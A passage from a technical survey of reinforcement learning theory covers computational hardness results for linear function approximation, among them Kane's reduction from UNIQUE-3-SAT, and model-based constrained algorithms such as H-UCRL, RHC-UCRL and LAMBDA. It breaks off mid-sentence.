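To prove that a learning problem is hard for every algorithm, not only for one like OLIVE, one must show that a fast learner would also quickly solve a problem that complexity theorists believe has no fast solution. In 2022, Kane gave the first such proof for reinforcement learning with linear function approximation. The learning problem in the proof has no safety limit, but the result extends almost immediately to constrained problems.

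### Few samples, but no fast algorithm

In Kane's setting, transitions are deterministic, rewards are random, and each state has two or three actions. The learner knows a $d$-dimensional feature vector $\psi$ for every state and every state-action pair. A single unknown vector $\theta$ gives both optimal value functions, $V^*(s) = \psi(s)^\top\theta$ and $Q^*(s,a) = \psi(s,a)^\top\theta$. The learner can ask for a sample reward, the next state or the features at any state, including states it has never visited, and each request takes one unit of time. The learner must return a policy whose expected total reward is within ¼ of the optimum.

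The bilinear classes of Du and colleagues include this setting, so a number of samples polynomial in $d$ is enough, regardless of the number of states. Kane's theorem shows that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm that runs in time polynomial in $d$ succeeds with probability 9/10, even with two actions. (RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which some polynomial-time randomised algorithm always says no when the answer is no, and says yes at least half the time when the answer is yes.) This was the first proven computational-statistical gap in reinforcement learning with function approximation, meaning a problem that can be solved with few samples but, under a standard assumption, not in polynomial time.

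### Turning a formula into a decision process

The proof starts from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem. Its input is a list of clauses such as $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \bar x_3$, which means "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_3$ is false". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. In UNIQUE-3-SAT, the formula is guaranteed to have at most one satisfying assignment. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that the problem is still hard with this guarantee, in the sense that a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for it would imply NP = RP.

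A clause that contains all three variables rules out exactly one of their eight assignments. For example, $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$ rules out 000, where every variable is false. Seven such clauses can therefore rule out every assignment except 110, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are true and $x_3$ is false.

Kane converts a formula with $v$ variables into a decision process:

- **States.** Each state has an assignment $w$ and a depth $l$, the number of moves so far. The agent starts with every variable false. The states form a tree, so two routes to the same assignment end in different states.
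- **Actions.** The three actions flip the three variables in the first clause that $w$ fails to satisfy.
- **Rewards.** The episode ends when $w$ satisfies the formula or when the depth reaches $H$. Only then can the agent earn a reward, which is 1 with probability
$$g(l,w) = \left(1 - \frac{l + \mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\right)^{r}$$
and 0 otherwise. Here $w^*$ is the satisfying assignment and $\mathrm{dist}$ counts the variables on which $w$ and $w^*$ differ. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, every reward is 0.

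The number $r$ is a parameter of the construction, and $H = v^r$. In the three-variable example, $r = 2$ gives $H = 9$.

At least one action always brings the agent closer to $w^*$. The current assignment makes all three parts of the chosen clause false, while $w^*$ makes at least one true, so at least one of the three variables has the wrong value. From 000, flipping $x_1$ or $x_2$ brings the agent closer to 110. Flipping $x_3$ takes it to 001, where all three values are wrong. From 100, only flipping $x_2$ brings it closer.

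### Why the optimal value function is linear

A correct flip increases the depth by 1 and reduces the distance by 1, so $l + \mathrm{dist}(w,w^*)$ stays the same. A wrong flip increases the sum by 2. The best policy therefore makes only correct flips, and the optimal value of every state is $g(l,w)$. In the example, the starting state has value $(1 - 2/12)^2 \approx 0.69$. The value stays at 0.69 after a correct first flip and drops to $(1 - 4/12)^2 \approx 0.44$ after the wrong one.

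The small rewards at depth $H$ are needed to keep this formula exact. From some states, too few steps remain for the agent to reach $w^*$. If the reward at depth $H$ were zero, the values of these states would be zero instead of $g(l,w)$.

To see that $g$ is linear in suitable features, write +1 for true and −1 for false. Then

$$\mathrm{dist}(w,w^*) = \tfrac12\Big(v - \sum_i w_i w_i^*\Big),$$

which is linear in the unknown $w^*$, and so $g$ is a polynomial of degree $r$ in $w^*$. For the example it expands to

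$$V^*(s) = \frac{1}{576}\Big[(21-2l)^2 + 3 \;+\; 2(21-2l)\sum_i w_i w_i^* \;+\; 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\, w_i^* w_j^*\Big].$$

The vector $\theta$ contains 1, the three values $w_i^*$ and the three products $w_i^*w_j^*$. The seven features are the coefficients of these entries, which the learner can compute from $w$ and $l$ alone. At the start, the bracket is $444 - 42 - 42 + 42 + 2 - 2 - 2 = 400$, and $400/576$ is again 0.69. In general, $2v^r$ features are enough. Because moves are deterministic and reward comes only at the end of an episode, an action can have the same features as the state it leads to, which makes $Q^*$ linear too.

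A learner with unlimited computing time needs few samples in this family. It picks any assignment that satisfies all the clauses it has seen so far and moves towards it, one flip at a time. If no available flip brings it closer, or if it arrives and the episode continues, then the chosen assignment violates the clause the learner is currently shown, so the learner can't have seen that clause before. With $m$ clauses, it therefore needs at most $m+1$ attempts of at most $v$ flips each. But picking an assignment that satisfies the known clauses is a satisfiability problem, and no known algorithm always solves such problems in polynomial time.

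### How a fast learner would solve the formula

Suppose a fast learner exists. Given a formula, one can run the learner in a simulation of the decision process without knowing $w^*$. The formula determines the transitions and features. If an assignment satisfies the formula, its distance from $w^*$ is zero, so its reward probability is known. Only the rewards at depth $H$ depend on the unknown distance, and the simulation replaces them with 0.

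The replacement is very unlikely to change what the learner observes. The true probability of a reward at depth $H$ is at most $v^{-r^2+r}$. With $v = 100$ and $r = 8$, this is $10^{-112}$, while the learner runs for at most $v^{r^2/4} = 10^{32}$ units of time. The learner's success probability therefore falls from 9/10 to no less than 7/8. If a satisfying assignment exists, the optimal value is at least ½, and a policy that ends at depth $H$ earns less than ¼ on average. A policy within ¼ of the optimum must therefore reach $w^*$. The reduction follows the returned policy to its end and checks whether the final assignment satisfies the formula, so it never answers yes when no solution exists.

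The parameter $r$ determines how hard the final rewards are to find. The number of features grows as $v^r$, but the rewards shrink roughly as $v^{-r^2}$. For a learner whose running time is $d^q$, setting $r = 8q$ makes the rewards too rare to find in the available time, while the whole simulation still runs in time polynomial in $v$. The two-action version replaces each choice among three variables with two successive choices between two actions, which requires $2v^{2r}$ features.

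Random rewards are essential to the proof. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) note in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that if rewards are deterministic too, an earlier algorithm solves the problem in time of order $dH$. In the example, an exact reward of $(2/12)^2$ at depth 9 would reveal that one variable is still wrong. Each exact reward gives a linear equation for $\theta$, and $d$ independent equations determine it. With random rewards, the learner almost always sees zero.

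### An exponential lower bound

The 2022 construction cannot hide its rewards from a learner that makes quasi-polynomially many attempts, which means slightly more than any polynomial. Kane and colleagues strengthened the result using the randomised exponential time hypothesis. This hypothesis says that, for some constant $c > 0$, no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT with $v$ variables in time $2^{cv}$. It is a stronger assumption than NP ≠ RP. Under it, no randomised algorithm solves the three-action problem with probability 9/10 in time

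$$\exp\!\big(\tilde O(\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}))\big).$$

The final rewards now have to be exponentially small. A reward that decreases exponentially with distance would be small enough, but an exponential is not a low-degree polynomial in $w^*$, so the value function would no longer be linear in a small number of features. Kane and colleagues solved this by dividing the episode into rounds, with the agent meeting each variable once per round. The reward probability is a product of low-degree polynomials, one per round, each approximating an exponential in the number of flips in that round.

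At any moment, the factors for completed rounds are known numbers. The best policy corrects the variables still available in this round and the rest in the next round, so only two factors depend on $w^*$. The value function is therefore a low-degree polynomial, even though the product over all rounds can be exponentially small.

This would fail if the agent could avoid flipping variables, because a round without flips has a factor of 1. The process therefore starts each round with unsatisfied clauses and makes the agent flip one variable from each. To guarantee enough of these clauses, the proof uses a version of 3-SAT in which each variable appears in at most $b$ clauses and every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula leaves at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of its clauses unsatisfied. An agent that has not nearly solved the formula must then make at least about $\epsilon v/b$ flips per round.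 Multiplying the factors over all rounds makes the final reward exponentially small in $v$. The basic version has about $v^4$ features and $v^4$ steps, which explains the exponent ¼.

The lower bound does not match the running time of known algorithms, which is $\exp(\tilde O(\min(d,\sqrt H)))$. Kane and colleagues nearly close the gap in $H$ with a second lower bound, $\exp(\tilde O(\sqrt H))$, but only when $d$ is at least $H^{\log H}$. They left open whether the same bound holds when $d$ is polynomial in $H$.

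### When the values of some policies are linear

*Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial qπ-Realizability* (Karimi and Tan, 2025) studies whether the problem becomes easier in an intermediate case, where the features also describe some suboptimal policies. The paper assumes that $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy in a fixed set $\Pi$. The learner must do almost as well as the best policy in $\Pi$, and can query a simulator at any state and action.

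The two policy sets both use a second known feature vector $\phi'(s,a)$ of dimension $d'$. A greedy policy chooses the action with the highest score $\phi'(s,a)^\top\theta'$. A softmax policy samples an action from the softmax of the same scores. Each set contains the policies for all values of $\theta'$.

Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best is NP-hard for the greedy set, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in $d$, $d'$ and $H$ unless P = NP. For the softmax set, Karimi and Tan prove that, under the randomised exponential time hypothesis and for a small enough constant error, no randomised algorithm succeeds with probability 9/10 in time

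$$\exp\!\left(o\!\left(\frac{d^{1/3}}{\mathrm{polylog}(d)}\right)\right).$$

Both proofs start from problems about satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible.

Many of the algorithms in earlier sections also use softmax policies, but in linear MDPs $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy, so the theorem does not apply there. The theorem shows that linear values for the softmax policies an algorithm might play are not, in general, enough for efficient learning. The algorithm may also need the values of other policies.

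### Exploration can be harder than prediction

In Kane's problem, the corresponding prediction task is linear regression, which is easy. With richer function classes, prediction itself can be intractable in the worst case, even though methods such as deep learning often work well in practice. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked whether reinforcement learning is harder than the regression it relies on.

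They study block MDPs, in which each observation $x$ comes from one of a small number $S$ of hidden states. VALOR's problems also have this structure, but here transitions may be random. An unknown decoder from a known class $\Phi$ maps each observation to its hidden state. The regression task is to predict a label whose average depends only on the hidden state. The reinforcement learning task is to explore by finding a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as possible.

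The separation relies on learning parities with noise, a problem from cryptography in which the task is to find a secret string of bits from samples. Each sample contains a random string $u$ and a bit that is 1 if $u$ and the secret have an odd number of 1s in common, and 0 otherwise. Noise flips this bit with probability $\tfrac12 - \delta$. If $\delta$ is small, the bit is almost useless, and Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$.

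In a simplified version of the construction, the hidden state is a bit $b$. Each observation contains a noisy parity sample with $b$ added to its last bit, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. An encrypted copy of $b$ makes the decoder exact, but nobody can read it without the secret. The agent chooses a bit $a$, and the next hidden state is $b + a$.

A regression learner has a noisy label for $b$. Adding it to the observation cancels $b$ and leaves an ordinary parity sample. If the label is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, the resulting bit is correct with probability $\tfrac12 + 2\delta\epsilon$. An exploring agent has no label, but it can cancel $b$ by adding the two observations from one episode and correcting for its own action. The noise from both observations remains, so the result is correct with probability only $\tfrac12 + 2\delta^2$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and labels that are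 correct 75% of the time, the regression learner's bits are correct 50.5% of the time and the exploring agent's bits 50.02% of the time.

The full construction uses longer episodes, because in a two-step problem random actions already reach every state fairly often. For any constant $C$, it gives a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least $(HAS\log|\Phi|)^C$ times as long as regression. Regression is only known to be easier on data that could come from running a policy in one of these MDPs, not on every dataset that the decoder class could describe.

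In a second theorem, Golowich and colleagues consider an agent that must maximise reward and can call a regression oracle. Under a different cryptographic assumption, the agent still needs exponential time unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. Useful labels are hard to find because, in these problems, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states, so comparing two sequences gives the agent nothing to predict.

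Regression is enough in some special cases, such as when the agent already has data covering every state or when episodes last one step. It is also enough in block MDPs with deterministic transitions, where an agent can explore by repeating fixed sequences of actions, as VALOR does. Kane's hard problems are also deterministic, but they have exponentially many states that don't reduce to a small set of hidden states.

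### Which regression is enough

*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) identifies a stronger form of regression, called two-context regression, that makes exploration in block MDPs possible. The learner receives a pair of observations and predicts a label whose average depends on both hidden states. To compare transitions, the algorithm collects real pairs of consecutive observations, mixes them with artificial pairs and uses two-context regression to train a predictor to tell them apart. It then groups observations that are equally likely to follow the same earlier observations and actions, learns a policy for reaching each group and repeats the process at the next step. The final set contains at most $H^2S^2$ policies, and the running time is polynomial, excluding the oracle's computation.

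They also proved the converse. If the decoder class includes two states that the agent can always recognise, which is a mild condition, any efficient exploration algorithm gives an efficient algorithm for two-context regression. The reduction predicts a label $y$ from observations $x_1$ and $x_2$ by simulating a two-step problem. The agent sees $x_1$ and chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1. It moves to $x_2$ with probability $1 - (a-y)^2$, and otherwise to a dummy state. To reach a particular hidden state as often as possible, the agent has to predict $y$ well for pairs that end there. An ordinary regression on $x_2$ then selects which of the resulting policies to use for each prediction.

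Ordinary regression is enough if the agent can also reset the environment to any observation it has seen. The agent can then repeat each action from the same starting observation many times and predict whether a new observation came from that starting observation or another. Because the starting observation is fixed, the predictor needs only the new observation as input. Together with the second theorem of Golowich and colleagues, this is strong evidence that resets make exploration computationally easier.

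The advantage does not extend to low-rank MDPs, where the learner must discover the features. Rohatgi and Foster give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding form of ordinary regression is not enough for exploration there, even with resets. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' algorithm for low-rank MDPs, which uses maximum-likelihood model fitting as well as regression.

### From unconstrained to safe learning

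All of these lower bounds apply to constrained learning. Giving every action in one of the hard problems a cost of 0 and setting the limit to $b = 1$ produces a CMDP in which every policy satisfies the limit with a margin of 1. The optimal policy is the same as in the original problem, and every policy's cost value function is 0, which is linear in any features. A fast algorithm for CMDPs with linear optimal value functions would therefore solve Kane's problem and, through it, UNIQUE-3-SAT. Assuming Slater's condition or a known safe policy doesn't remove the hardness, because this CMDP already satisfies both assumptions.

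The same argument rules out efficient algorithms with small regret. Suppose a learner runs in polynomial time per episode and has expected regret of at most $C\sqrt K$, with $C$ polynomial in $d$. After $1{,}600\,C^2$ episodes, its expected average loss is at most $1/40$. Losses are never negative, because no policy can do better than the optimum, so by Markov's inequality a policy chosen at random from those played loses ¼ or more with probability at most 1/10. That policy therefore solves Kane's problem with probability at least 9/10.

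Finite CMDPs, by contrast, have polynomial-time algorithms even with a binding constraint. The hardness in these proofs therefore comes from function approximation, not from the constraint. The proofs don't rule out that a constraint can add difficulty.

A theorem in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) limits how much computational difficulty the constraint can add in many cases. The paper's method turns any solver for unconstrained discounted problems into one for CMDPs, given a simulator and Slater's condition. It adjusts a multiplier $\lambda$ and repeatedly runs the solver to maximise $r + \lambda u$, where $u$ is a utility that must stay above a threshold. If the solver's error is at most $f$ times the largest possible reward per step, and the policy evaluation error is at most $f$, then the final mixture of policies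 loses at most $4f$ in reward and falls short of the threshold by at most $6f$. With an effective horizon of 10 steps, a margin of 1 and $f = 0.1$, the theorem sets the number of solver calls at 4 million. The number of calls is large but grows only polynomially.

The solver has to work for every weighted reward $r + \lambda u$. In linear MDPs, and whenever $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy, the values for this reward are also linear, because a sum of linear functions is linear. Linearity can fail when only the optimal values for $r$ and $u$ are linear. Consider two states with the same features. In the first, one action earns reward 1 and the other earns utility 1. In the second, one action earns both and the other earns nothing. The best reward is 1 in both states, and so is the best utility. But the best value of $r + u$ is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so no function of the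 shared features can represent it. Under this weakest assumption, a constraint may therefore add difficulties that the unconstrained problem does not have.

### Problems the proofs do not cover

These worst-case results provide little information about problems of ordinary size. If a learner solved the three-action problem in time $d$, the 2022 reduction would turn it into an algorithm for UNIQUE-3-SAT with running time of order $v^{24}$. Ignoring constants, this is faster than trying all $2^v$ assignments only for formulas with more than about 180 variables, which correspond to learning problems with more than $10^{18}$ features. The hard problems also encode logical formulas in their transitions, and there is no particular reason to expect the same structure in a driving or robotics task.

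The hardness results don't apply to linear MDPs, because a learner can estimate the value of any policy there by regression. In Kane's construction, by contrast, the features describe only optimal play. The value of a policy such as "always flip the first variable in the clause" depends on the order and content of all the clauses it meets. For linear CMDPs with fixed-length episodes, Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time and keeps every episode safe. The proofs also don't address Ghosh and colleagues' non-convex planning problem for long-run average reward, which arises in linear MDPs as well.

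Problems in which $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy, but the transitions need not be, fall between these cases. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in qπ-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for CMDPs of this kind, using a simulator that can restart from any state the learner has already visited. The algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$ times a polynomial in $d$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss of reward. With high probability, the policy it returns meets the constraint exactly.

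The algorithm, Confident-NPG-CMDP, keeps a small core set of state-action pairs whose features cover the directions it has met so far:

1. Starting from each pair in the core set, run the current policy in the simulator and record the total reward and utility.
2. If a run meets a pair whose features the core set does not cover, stop the run, add the pair to the core set and collect data from there too.
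3. Fit linear estimates of the policy's reward and utility values by least squares.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with a higher weighted value, and adjust the multiplier.

Each new pair adds a direction missing from the core set, so the set stops growing after about $d$ additions, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm can also reuse one batch of data for several policy updates by reweighting it for each changed policy. It never searches a confidence set. When it reaches an unfamiliar state, it restarts the simulator there, whereas an agent without resets would have to plan a way back.

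Simulator access alone does not make learning efficient, since Kane's learner can query any state and still faces a hard problem. Efficient learning here also relies on every policy having a linear value function, which makes the regressions in step 3 accurate. The guarantee covers only the returned policy, a mixture that meets the constraint on average, so runs in the simulator may violate the constraint.

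An agent learning in the real environment usually can't reset it. Ke and colleagues' efficient algorithm works without resets, but only when transitions are deterministic. It is still an open question whether an efficient online algorithm exists for random transitions, with or without a safety limit.

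## Learned dynamics in continuous control: optimism approximated by policy search

A robot's state is a list of real numbers, such as joint angles and velocities. To control such systems, model-based deep learning methods train neural networks to predict the next state and then search for a good policy in simulation. The hardness proofs do not rule out this approach, but nobody knows an efficient exact planner for neural network dynamics in general. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) proves bounds on regret and strong violation for the RHC-UCRL algorithm and also implements it with neural networks. The theorem assumes exact solutions to two planning problems in every episode, while the implementation approximates them with gradient steps.

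### Calibrated models

RHC-UCRL extends H-UCRL, an algorithm for continuous control that has no safety limit. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) introduced H-UCRL. The next state is $s_{h+1} = f(s_h,a_h) + \omega_h$, where $f$ is unknown and $\omega_h$ is random noise. The agent fits a model to past data that returns a prediction $\mu(s,a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s,a)$ for each coordinate of the next state. The uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so it shrinks as the agent learns, while the noise stays the same.

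The model is calibrated if, with high probability,

$$|f(s,a) - \mu(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

in every coordinate, for all states, actions and episodes at once. The number $\beta$ sets the width of the band. The functions that stay inside the band are the plausible dynamics, and together they form the confidence set.

Gaussian processes put a probability distribution over smooth functions and compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in closed form. They are calibrated if $f$ is smooth enough. Neural networks handle many dimensions and large data sets better, but they are not calibrated in general. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. If all of them make the same mistake, the band is narrow and in the wrong place. Curi and colleagues note that one can recalibrate a network's one-step predictions after training.

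### Choosing a model by choosing extra actions

Curi and colleagues call the joint search over policies and plausible dynamics intractable in general. They rewrite each plausible function as

$$\tilde f(s,a) = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta(s,a),$$

where every coordinate of $\eta$ lies between −1 and 1. Choosing a model is then the same as choosing $\eta$, and the planner can treat $\eta$ as a second set of controls. Curi and colleagues call these hallucinated controls, because the agent plans as if it could steer the outcome anywhere within the band. A robot with 17 state variables and 6 motors gets 23 controls in simulation, but only the 6 real ones act on the robot.

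For example, suppose a cart must travel 1.2 metres in ten steps. The model predicts that it can move at most 0.1 metres per step, plus or minus 0.05. With the hallucinated control at its maximum, the planned distance is 1.5 metres, so the agent considers the goal reachable and attempts it. If the new data confirm the prediction and reduce the uncertainty to 0.01 metres, the most favourable plan covers only 1.1 metres, and the agent gives up on the goal.

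As in the extended linear programme for finite problems, the confidence set limits the model separately at each state and action, so the planner can choose $\eta$ in one state without restricting it in another. But the resulting control problem has nonlinear dynamics, and Curi and colleagues describe it as still intractable over general functions $\eta$. They show that searching over sufficiently smooth functions is enough, and assume a "greedy oracle", a routine that finds the best policy for a single given model. In practice they use policy search, which adjusts the weights of a policy network by gradient steps, or online planning, which optimises a short sequence of actions at every step. Neither method guarantees the best policy or indicates how far the result is from it.

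The regret bound has a factor exponential in the episode length. An earlier optimistic algorithm by Chowdhury and Gopalan avoids that factor, but it requires knowing how sensitive the value function is to the state, and they considered it impossible to implement. Curi and colleagues regard the exponential factor as a tradeoff for a practical algorithm.

In the H-UCRL experiments, optimism mattered most when large actions were penalized. In one task, an agent had to swing up a pendulum and earned reward only near the top. Without an action penalty, every exploration method succeeded. With a penalty of 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded, while the others learned policies that left the pendulum at the bottom. On two robot-arm tasks with smooth rewards, all methods performed equally well.

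Thompson sampling, which plans in a single model drawn at random, was one of the weaker methods. Curi and colleagues approximated it by picking one of five networks and using it for a whole episode. Favourable predictions for different regions of the state space may come from different networks, so there may be no single network that predicts success for the whole manoeuvre. H-UCRL builds a new band from all five networks at every step, so it can combine these predictions.

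Later implementations sometimes sample $\eta$ at random instead of optimising over it. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) compares its method with a version of H-UCRL that draws several random values of $\eta$ at each simulated step and keeps the next state with the highest immediate reward. This is much simpler but weaker. If a useful perturbation needs the right sign in each of ten state variables, a random draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. If reward is zero except near a distant goal, immediate rewards do not indicate which perturbation leads towards it.

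### An adversary and a safety limit

RHC-UCRL adds an adversary, whose action $\bar a_h$ also affects the next state, so the next state becomes $f(s_h,a_h,\bar a_h)$ plus noise. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may react by blocking it. The agent's policy $\pi$ must keep the expected total utility $J_u$ at or above a threshold $b$, whatever policy $\bar\pi$ the adversary follows:

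$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J_r(\pi,\bar\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\bar\pi} J_u(\pi,\bar\pi) \ge b .$$

A multiplier does not work here, because the adversary that most reduces the reward may not be the one that most reduces the utility. Suppose a policy gets a reward of 0 and a utility of 1 against adversary A, and the reverse against adversary B. Its worst reward and worst utility are both 0. But with a multiplier of 1, the weighted sum is 1 against either adversary, which overstates how well the policy does in the worst case.

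Ganguly and colleagues instead subtract $\lambda[b - J_u]_+$ from the reward, with a large fixed $\lambda$. With $b = ½$ and $\lambda = 10$, the policy in the example scores 0 against A and $1 - 5 = -4$ against B. The adversary therefore chooses B, and the policy's low score reflects the violation. If a policy meets the threshold against every adversary, the penalty is always zero, and the adversary can lower the score only by lowering the reward.

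The learner does not know $f$, so it estimates both totals with hallucinated controls. Write $J^{(o)}$ for the highest total that any plausible dynamics allow and $J^{(p)}$ for the lowest. In episode $t$ the algorithm solves two problems:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_t &\in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\bar\pi}\; \Big( J_r^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi) - \lambda\big[b - J_u^{(o)}(\pi,\bar\pi)\big]_+ \Big), \\
\bar\pi_t &\in \arg\min_{\bar\pi}\; \Big( J_r^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi) - \lambda\big[b - J_u^{(p)}(\pi_t,\bar\pi)\big]_+ \Big).
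\end{aligned}
$$

Solving the first problem gives an agent policy that does well against its worst adversary under favourable dynamics. Solving the second gives the adversary policy that harms this agent most under unfavourable dynamics. The learner then plays the two policies against each other for one episode and adds the transitions to its data. The learner must therefore control the disturbance during training, which is possible in a simulator but not in real traffic.

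### The regret and violation bounds

The theorem assumes a calibrated model and noise without heavy tails. It also assumes that the dynamics, the uncertainty, the rewards, the utilities and both policies are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their outputs differ by at most a constant times the difference in their inputs. With $\lambda = T^\kappa$ for some $\kappa$ between 0 and ½, regret and strong violation over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps are at most of order

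$$(L_r + \lambda L_u)\,\beta_T^H C^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_u(1+\alpha)\,\beta_T^H C^H H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$$

respectively. Here $L_r$ and $L_u$ are the Lipschitz constants of reward and utility, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how much uncertainty the model can still encounter over $T$ episodes. It grows slowly for common Gaussian processes.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ makes both bounds grow faster than their explicit $\sqrt T$ factor. In the regret bound, $\lambda$ multiplies $L_u$, so the bound grows as $T^{1/2+\kappa}$, ignoring $\beta_T$ and $\Gamma_T$. In the violation bound, $\alpha$ is the violation that the penalty still allows. By the argument that Ghosh and colleagues used for their capped multiplier, this is at most about $H/\lambda$ per episode, or $HT^{1-\kappa}$ in total. With $\kappa = 1/4$, both bounds grow as $T^{3/4}$. Ganguly and colleagues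 state that regret and violation are sublinear if $\beta_T^H\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. Regret requires a stricter condition because of the factor $\lambda$, and the product must grow more slowly than $T^{1/2-\kappa}$.

The horizon has a much larger effect. The base of the exponential factor is

$$C = (1 + L_f + 2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1 + L_\pi^2 + L_{\bar\pi}^2},$$

where the constants belong to the dynamics, the uncertainty and the two policies. If $C = 2$ and an episode has 20 steps, $C^H$ is about a million. If $\beta_T$ is also 2, the two factors together are about $10^{12}$.

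The exponential comes from comparing the planned trajectory with the real one. After one step they differ by the model's error. At the next step the dynamics can stretch this difference, and the policies can stretch it further because they react to two different states. An upright pole behaves like this, because small differences in its angle grow quickly. But part of the factor is an artefact of the proof. When $L_f = 1$, the uncertainty is the same everywhere, and the policies ignore the state, differences do not grow, yet the formula still gives $C = 2$. This is because the proof adds the 1 in the first bracket to simplify an expression whose base would otherwise be 1 in this case.

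### What the implementation runs

Ganguly and colleagues list among their contributions that RHC-UCRL is "computationally efficient". Below the pseudocode, they write that its two optimisation problems are "hard to solve directly" and refer the reader to the experiments for an efficient method. The theorem applies only when both problems are solved exactly, so the efficiency claim is about an approximation that the theorem does not cover.

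The implementation represents the agent, the adversary and the hallucinated controls as neural networks, and uses an ensemble of networks as the model of the dynamics. It also trains two critics, networks that estimate future totals. The optimistic critic serves the agent and the pessimistic one serves the adversary. Training has two parts:

1. Using the optimistic critic, move the agent and the optimistic $\eta$ uphill by gradient steps, and move a temporary adversary downhill.
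2. Hold the agent fixed. Using the pessimistic critic, move the real adversary and the pessimistic $\eta$ downhill.

The critics estimate discounted totals over an infinite horizon instead of totals over $H$ steps. Ganguly and colleagues set $\lambda$ by hand and do not describe recalibrating the ensemble. They also do not explain how critics that learn from single steps incorporate a penalty that depends on the expected utility of the whole episode.

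The experiments compare the method on two small simulated tasks with RH-UCRL, an earlier version with an adversary but no safety limit. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart while the adversary disturbs the cart's velocity and the pole's rotation. The cost is the distance from the centre, and its total must stay below 30. With $\lambda = 30$, the method's reward came close to the maximum of 500 after about 4,000 episodes, and its cost stayed below the limit. RH-UCRL earned slightly less reward and persistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes.

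In Pendulum, the agent applies torque to keep a pendulum upright and incurs a cost of 1 at every step where its height is below 0.7. With $\lambda = 50$, performance stabilised after about 1,000 episodes and the cost stayed within the limit. RH-UCRL earned more reward but remained over the limit throughout the evaluation.

The results suggest that the penalty works on these tasks, but RH-UCRL is easy to beat on safety because it ignores the cost. Ganguly and colleagues did not compare RHC-UCRL with any other constrained algorithm. The experiments also do not test the bounds, since a reward of 500 in CartPole takes 500 steps and $2^{500}$ is about $10^{150}$.

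### The steps that need exact planning

Let $F_t(\pi,\bar\pi)$ be the penalised score in the first of the two problems, and $\pi^*$ the best policy that meets the threshold against every adversary. The regret proof begins with

$$\min_{\bar\pi} J_r(\pi^*,\bar\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\bar\pi} F_t(\pi^*,\bar\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\bar\pi} F_t(\pi_t,\bar\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi^*$ incurs no penalty and optimistic estimates can only raise its reward. The second holds because $\pi_t$ maximises the worst-case score, which the gradient method does not guarantee. This step plays the same role as line 3 of the OptCMDP proof, and in both proofs any amount by which the planner falls short of the maximum adds directly to the regret.

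Gradient steps can miss the maximum because the policy network gets stuck at a local optimum, or because the opposing updates of agent and adversary cycle, as those of the policy and the multiplier can in finite problems. Unlike a linear programming solver, this training method gives no bound on how far its result is from the optimum.

A later line of the regret proof also requires the adversary $\bar\pi_t$ to be an exact solution to the second problem, and this matters for safety too. The theorem counts violations only against the adversary that the learner played. If that adversary is an exact solution, the penalty extends the guarantee to all others, up to about $H/\lambda$ per episode plus model error. If gradient descent finds only a weak adversary, the agent may meet the limit throughout training and still break it when a stronger disturbance appears.

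Even with exact planning, the settings used in the experiments would allow a large constraint violation. In CartPole, $H/\lambda$ is $500/30$, or about 17, which is more than half of the cost limit. The trained agent did better than this worst case.

### Five sampled models

LAMBDA, an algorithm from As, Usmanova and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, replaces the set of plausible dynamics with a handful of samples. Its planning problem has no adversary:

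$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{p\in\mathcal P}\, J_r(\pi,p) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p'\in\mathcal P} J_c(\pi,p') \le b,$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the set of plausible models. The agent judges reward by the most favourable model and cost by the least favourable one. LAMBDA approximates both maxima by drawing five models from an approximate posterior, a probability distribution over the network's weights given the data. It simulates the current policy in each model for 15 steps and uses critics to estimate what follows. The highest of the five reward estimates and the highest of the five cost estimates then stand in for the two maxima. The policy is a neural network, which LAMBDA trains by gradient steps on a Lagrangian with a squared penalty like that of OptAug-CMDP.

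Five samples can easily miss the model that matters. If 5% of the posterior is optimistic enough to make a good plan look worthwhile, the chance that five samples include such a model is

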